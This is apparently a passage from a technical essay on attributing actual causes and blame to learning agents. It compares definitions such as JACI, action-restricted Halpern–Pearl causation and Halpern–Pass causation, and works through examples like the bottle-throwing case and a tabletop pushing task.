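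Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments*, look for the causes of particular events in environments where learning agents act. They object that too many things count as causes under existing definitions. Suppose a robot pushes a block from position 50 to 52 while an obstacle stands behind the robot at position 20. If the obstacle had been right in front of the block, the block would not have reached 52, so the obstacle's position passes the but-for test. It would pass even if the obstacle were three million metres away, and so would the position of every other object in the room.

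Their alternative, the functional actual cause, divides the possible states into regions. Each region has a list of variables, and any two states in the region that agree on those variables have the same outcome. An event X = x is a functional actual cause of Y = y if four conditions hold:

- Both events happened.
- Another value of X would have changed the outcome, possibly with a witness held at its actual values.
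- The actual state lies in the region whose list is X.
- The division is as economical as possible, meaning that it minimises the sum, over all regions, of the number of states times the length of the list.

In an example with 12 states, an exhaustive search identified the obstacle as a cause only in the two states where it blocked the robot's next step, while the but-for test identified it as a cause in six states.

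For larger environments, Chuck and colleagues train two networks together, a method they call JACI (Joint Optimization for Actual Cause Inference). One network marks some of the variables in each state as causes, and the other predicts the outcome from the marked variables alone. Training penalises both prediction errors and marks, so a variable tends to keep its mark only in states where it is needed to predict the outcome.

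The table compares JACI's error rate with those of three other methods. One measures how strongly a network's prediction responds to small changes in a variable, another measures how much attention weight the variable receives, and the third measures how much the prediction varies when the variable takes random values.

| Test | JACI | Small changes | Attention | Random values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
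| Chain of three vectors | 9.3% | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| Vectors with 20 dimensions | 7.7% | 8.0% | 43% | 45% |
| Pushing a block in two dimensions | 13% | 22% | 39% | 41% |
| Simplified Breakout game | 3.6% | 10% | 16% | 35% |

JACI did best even though each competing method used its most favourable threshold. Without tuning, however, it can mark every variable or none. In the last two tests, the correct answers came from the simulator's record of which objects interacted, so the scores measure how well a method detects interactions, not how well it handles preemption.

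JACI also needs someone to supply the variables, which in the pushing test included the gripper, the block and each obstacle. Suppose a latent model instead stored the sum and the difference of the pusher's and obstacle's positions. When the obstacle is far away, the block's movement depends only on the pusher's position, but calculating that position requires both latent variables. JACI would have to mark both in almost every state, and each depends partly on the distant obstacle's position.

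Choosing variables by hand can also build the verdict into the model. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) considers a bottle variable with three values: intact, shattered by Suzy's rock, and shattered by Billy's rock. Suzy's throw is then a but-for cause of "shattered by Suzy's rock", but the paper acknowledges that this "borders on cheating", because whoever assigns the value must already know the cause.

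### Holding only actions fixed

In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic study teams of agents that each have only partial information and act over several steps. They take the causal model and context as given, and allow only actions to be causes or part of the witness.

Under this restriction, recoding a model's latent variables does not change the verdict. If two models give the same outcome for every way of fixing some of the actions in the actual context, they must also give the same verdicts.

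With this restriction, the method still finds some causes that the but-for test misses. In one example, an assassin poisons a victim's water and would have poisoned it a step later if it had not already contained poison, so the victim would have died even without the first poisoning. But the assassin's actual second action was to do nothing, and if we hold that action fixed, the first poisoning is a cause. The method fails when the fact we need to hold fixed is not an action. It counts Suzy's and Billy's throws only as a joint cause, because "Billy's rock does not hit" is not something anyone did. The sliding blue block raises the same problem in the tabletop example.

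Triantafyllou and colleagues also propose a new definition. It starts with a smallest set of changed actions that would have prevented the outcome. The cause consists of the actions in this set whose agents would have had the same information as they actually did. The remaining actions form the contingency, which plays the role of the witness but need not match what happened. The only fact about an agent's information that the definition uses is whether it would have been the same, so recoding each agent's information separately and invertibly does not change the verdict.

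The two definitions often disagree. In half of the games of a team version of Goofspiel (a card game) with 12 agent actions, the causes under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition included at least two actions that the new definition treats as contingencies. Correcting such differences changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a maximum total of 50% to 112%, depending on the method of calculating responsibility.

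Transition probabilities alone do not determine what would have happened in a single case. To settle this, Triantafyllou and colleagues assume a class of equations called Gumbel-max models, in which a different action can change the observed outcome to another only if it makes the other outcome more likely relative to the observed one. If glasses fall after 70% of pushes and 40% of the time otherwise, a glass that stood after a push would also have stood without one. This assumption narrows the probability of necessity from the earlier range of 43% to 86% to exactly 43%.

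### Anchoring the learned variables

The number of labels needed depends on how much ambiguity other assumptions have already removed. If a theorem identifies 20 latents up to an affine map, each true variable is a weighted sum of the learned latents plus a constant. Exact labels for that variable on 21 sufficiently varied images are enough to determine the 20 weights and the constant. If the mixing function can be any smooth invertible function, no finite number of labels is enough, because functions that agree on every labelled image can still differ on other images.

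Interventions can replace labels, but recovering each latent separately from still images usually takes one or two perfect interventions per latent. In the optical experiment with lamps and polarisers, training with labels was also more reliable.

Labels do not show what would happen if someone held the labelled variable fixed. Suppose a network has learned BH, "Billy's rock hits", perfectly from labels. Its other latent variable is H′, which is 1 when exactly one rock hits, and its equations are:

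- H′ := ST or BT
- BH := BT and not ST
- BS := H′ or BH

These equations give the right values for every combination of throws. But if we take away Suzy's throw and hold BH at 0, H′ is still 1 because Billy threw, and the bottle still shatters. So Suzy's throw has no witness, even though the model contains the variable that should provide one.

Blocking Billy's rock in a trial where Suzy doesn't throw would expose the error, because the real bottle would survive. A robot could run the equivalent trial on the tabletop by holding the blue block still and not pushing the red one. The robot would need a way to stop the blue block without disturbing anything else that matters, and a scene similar enough to the original.

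### What all the models agree on

Without labels or experiments, an investigator can report only the verdicts supported by every model that fits the data and meets the stated assumptions. In both the original bottle model and the recoding with H′ in place of BH, Billy's throw was not a cause by itself, and Suzy's throw was at least part of a cause. The two models give different verdicts on whether her throw was a cause by itself.

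Adding another model can remove even these points of agreement. Suppose a network stores Billy's throw and a variable R that is 1 when exactly one child throws, so R := ST xor BT and BS := BT or R. The decoder can draw the two hits correctly, because they follow from the throws. When both children throw, R is 0. If we hold R at 0 and remove Billy's throw, the bottle survives, so Billy's throw is a cause by itself. Removing Suzy's throw never saves the bottle while Billy throws, so her throw is not even part of a cause.

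| Claim | Original model | Recoding with H′ | Model with R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw alone is a cause | Yes | No | No |
| Billy's throw alone is a cause | No | No | Yes |
| The two throws form a joint cause | No | Yes | No |
| Either throw alone would have shattered the bottle | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| With neither throw, the bottle would have survived | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three models support the last two claims, so the investigator can still say that the pair of throws mattered. (The pair is not a joint cause in every model, because a joint cause must not contain a smaller one.)

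Halpern and Pass's definition of explanation gives a similar result. It considers every context that someone thinks possible, and uncertainty about the equations can be part of the context. Roughly, a set of facts explains an outcome if the facts would bring it about in every such context, if at least one of them is a cause or part of a cause wherever the facts and the outcome both hold, and if no smaller set would do. The definition assumes a single set of variables, but we can check its conditions in each bottle model separately. If only the first two models are possible, Suzy's throw explains the shattering. Once we add the model with R, only the two throws together explain it.

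Reporting only the verdicts that all admissible models share ensures that no admissible model contradicts the report, but the result depends on which models are admissible. A single contrived model can remove a verdict that all the others share, and nobody can list every recoding of a large network. Recoding does not affect the but-for test for a single observable action, so the investigator can run that test first and consider other codings only if the action fails it.

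### Weighting the models

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a degree. Using the original Halpern–Pearl definition, they give a cause responsibility 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of variables whose actual values we must change before the outcome depends on that cause. A non-cause has responsibility 0. If someone wins an election 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each winning voter's responsibility is 1.

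The degree of blame is the average responsibility over the situations that someone considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and nobody knows which one of their rifles holds the only live bullet. The marksman with the bullet has responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern define blame using the agent's beliefs before acting. They also discuss using beliefs held after the event, as an investigator would.

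In the original bottle model, Suzy's responsibility is 1, because holding BH at its actual value requires no change, and Billy's is 0. In the recoding with H′, each throw becomes decisive once we remove the other, so each child's responsibility is 1/2. If the two models have equal weight, Suzy's degree of blame is 3/4 and Billy's is 1/4.

Triantafyllou and colleagues describe a version of responsibility that also works with the modified definition. It divides the number of an agent's actions in a cause by the combined size of the cause and its witness, and takes the largest value. The next table uses both methods, with latent variables allowed in the witness.

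| Model | Suzy, original definition | Billy, original definition | Suzy, modified definition | Billy, modified definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Recoding with H′ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average of these two | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Model with R | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average of all three | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Adding the third model makes the children equally blameworthy under either definition, although nobody has learned anything new about the rocks. Equal weights therefore need a justification, which the data can't provide if the models fit equally well. The marksmen's case is different because exactly one rifle held the bullet, and the probabilities describe uncertainty about which one. The bottle models can describe the same throws and hits in different variables, so it is unclear what a probability of one half for each model would refer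 to.

The same difficulty arises with continuous ambiguities. In the rotated tabletop model, the push counts as a cause of the fall at half of all rotation angles. Weighting every angle equally would give a 50% probability that the push caused it, but this number comes from the choice of coordinates, not from evidence about the glass.

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) offers a measure that avoids this problem. Blameworthiness is the amount by which an action raised the probability of the outcome, adjusted for how burdensome the alternative action would have been. If Suzy thought there was a 60% chance that Billy would throw, her throw raised the probability of shattering from 60% to 100%, so her blameworthiness is 0.4 before that adjustment. This value is the same in all three bottle models because it depends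 only on what happens under each action.

However, the measure does not determine who broke the bottle. If Suzy had been certain that Billy would throw, her blameworthiness would be 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find a similar result disconcerting for fishermen who together exhaust a fish stock. If each justifiably expects the others to overfish, each may have little blameworthiness, though the group has a great deal. The probabilities used here also need a defence. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge a doctor who failed to read a warning by the probabilities the doctor should have had. But these probabilities concern what would happen, so evidence can count for or against them in a way that it cannot for the weights of equivalent codings.

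### Changing the definition

Halpern and Pass drop the requirement that a witness consist of variables with particular values. Under their definition, A is a cause of B if A and B are both true and, for some permitted true statement C, B would have been false if A had been false and C had still been true. A must also be minimal. The definition applies to any framework that determines what would have happened under different circumstances, even one without structural equations.

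This helps with the recoded bottle model, where no single variable represents Billy's miss, but the statement "SH and H′ are equal" does. If we allow that statement as C, Suzy's throw is a cause, because the bottle survives when ST, SH and H′ are all 0.

Unfortunately, Billy's throw then becomes a cause too. When Halpern and Pass apply their definition to structural causal models, they let the variables in C take any values that make C true. We can therefore remove Billy's throw and set SH and H′ to 0 even though Suzy still throws, and the bottle survives. They point out the same problem in the original model, where permitting "SH = 0 or BH = 0" makes Billy's throw a cause.

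The definition would be useless if C could be any statement. Suppose Billy sneezed, and let C be "Billy sneezed or the bottle is intact". C is true because he sneezed. If he had not sneezed and C had still been true, the bottle would have been intact, so the definition would count his sneeze as a cause of the shattering. Halpern and Pass prove that if C can only list the values of variables, the definition gives the same verdicts as the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, so the original and recoded models still disagree.

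Another option is to rank possible worlds by how close they are to the actual one, without mentioning any model's variables. The comparison is among worlds where Billy's rock doesn't hit. Billy's throw is not a cause if Suzy's rock still hits in the closest such world where he doesn't throw. Suzy's throw is a cause if neither rock hits in the closest such world where she doesn't throw. But a different ranking can reverse the verdict on Billy. Halpern and Pass describe one in which the closest world without Billy's throw is one where neither child throws, which makes his throw a cause.

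The verdict therefore depends on which statements are permitted and how worlds are ranked, instead of directly on the choice of variables. This is still an improvement for an investigator, because people can debate whether to hold fixed the statement "the blue block did not touch the glass" without knowing how a network numbers its latents. The network must still predict what would happen without the push if that statement stayed true, because the definition can't supply that prediction.

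### What to report with a verdict

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* observes that disagreements about causes often come down to disagreements about the causal model. Someone who attributes an effect to an AI agent should therefore report enough for others to find the source of a disagreement:

- the action, the outcome, and the alternative action considered
- the result of the but-for test
- the definition of a cause and, if the but-for test failed, the fact held fixed, in ordinary words
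- how the investigator found that fact in the network, including any labels or alignment map
- any experiment that changed that fact separately from the agent's action
- the assumptions used to work out what would have happened on this particular occasion
- the verdicts of other models that fit equally well, including retrained ones, listed separately before any average

In the tabletop example, the investigators might report that the glass would have fallen even without the push, but that the push was an actual cause under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, with the blue block's failure to touch the glass held fixed. They would add that they found this contact variable using labelled images, that the glass stayed up in trials where they held the blue block still and did not push the red one, and that the verdict was the same across five retrained models. If they had run no such trials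 and the verdict had varied across the retrained models, they could report the but-for result but should leave open whether the push was an actual cause.
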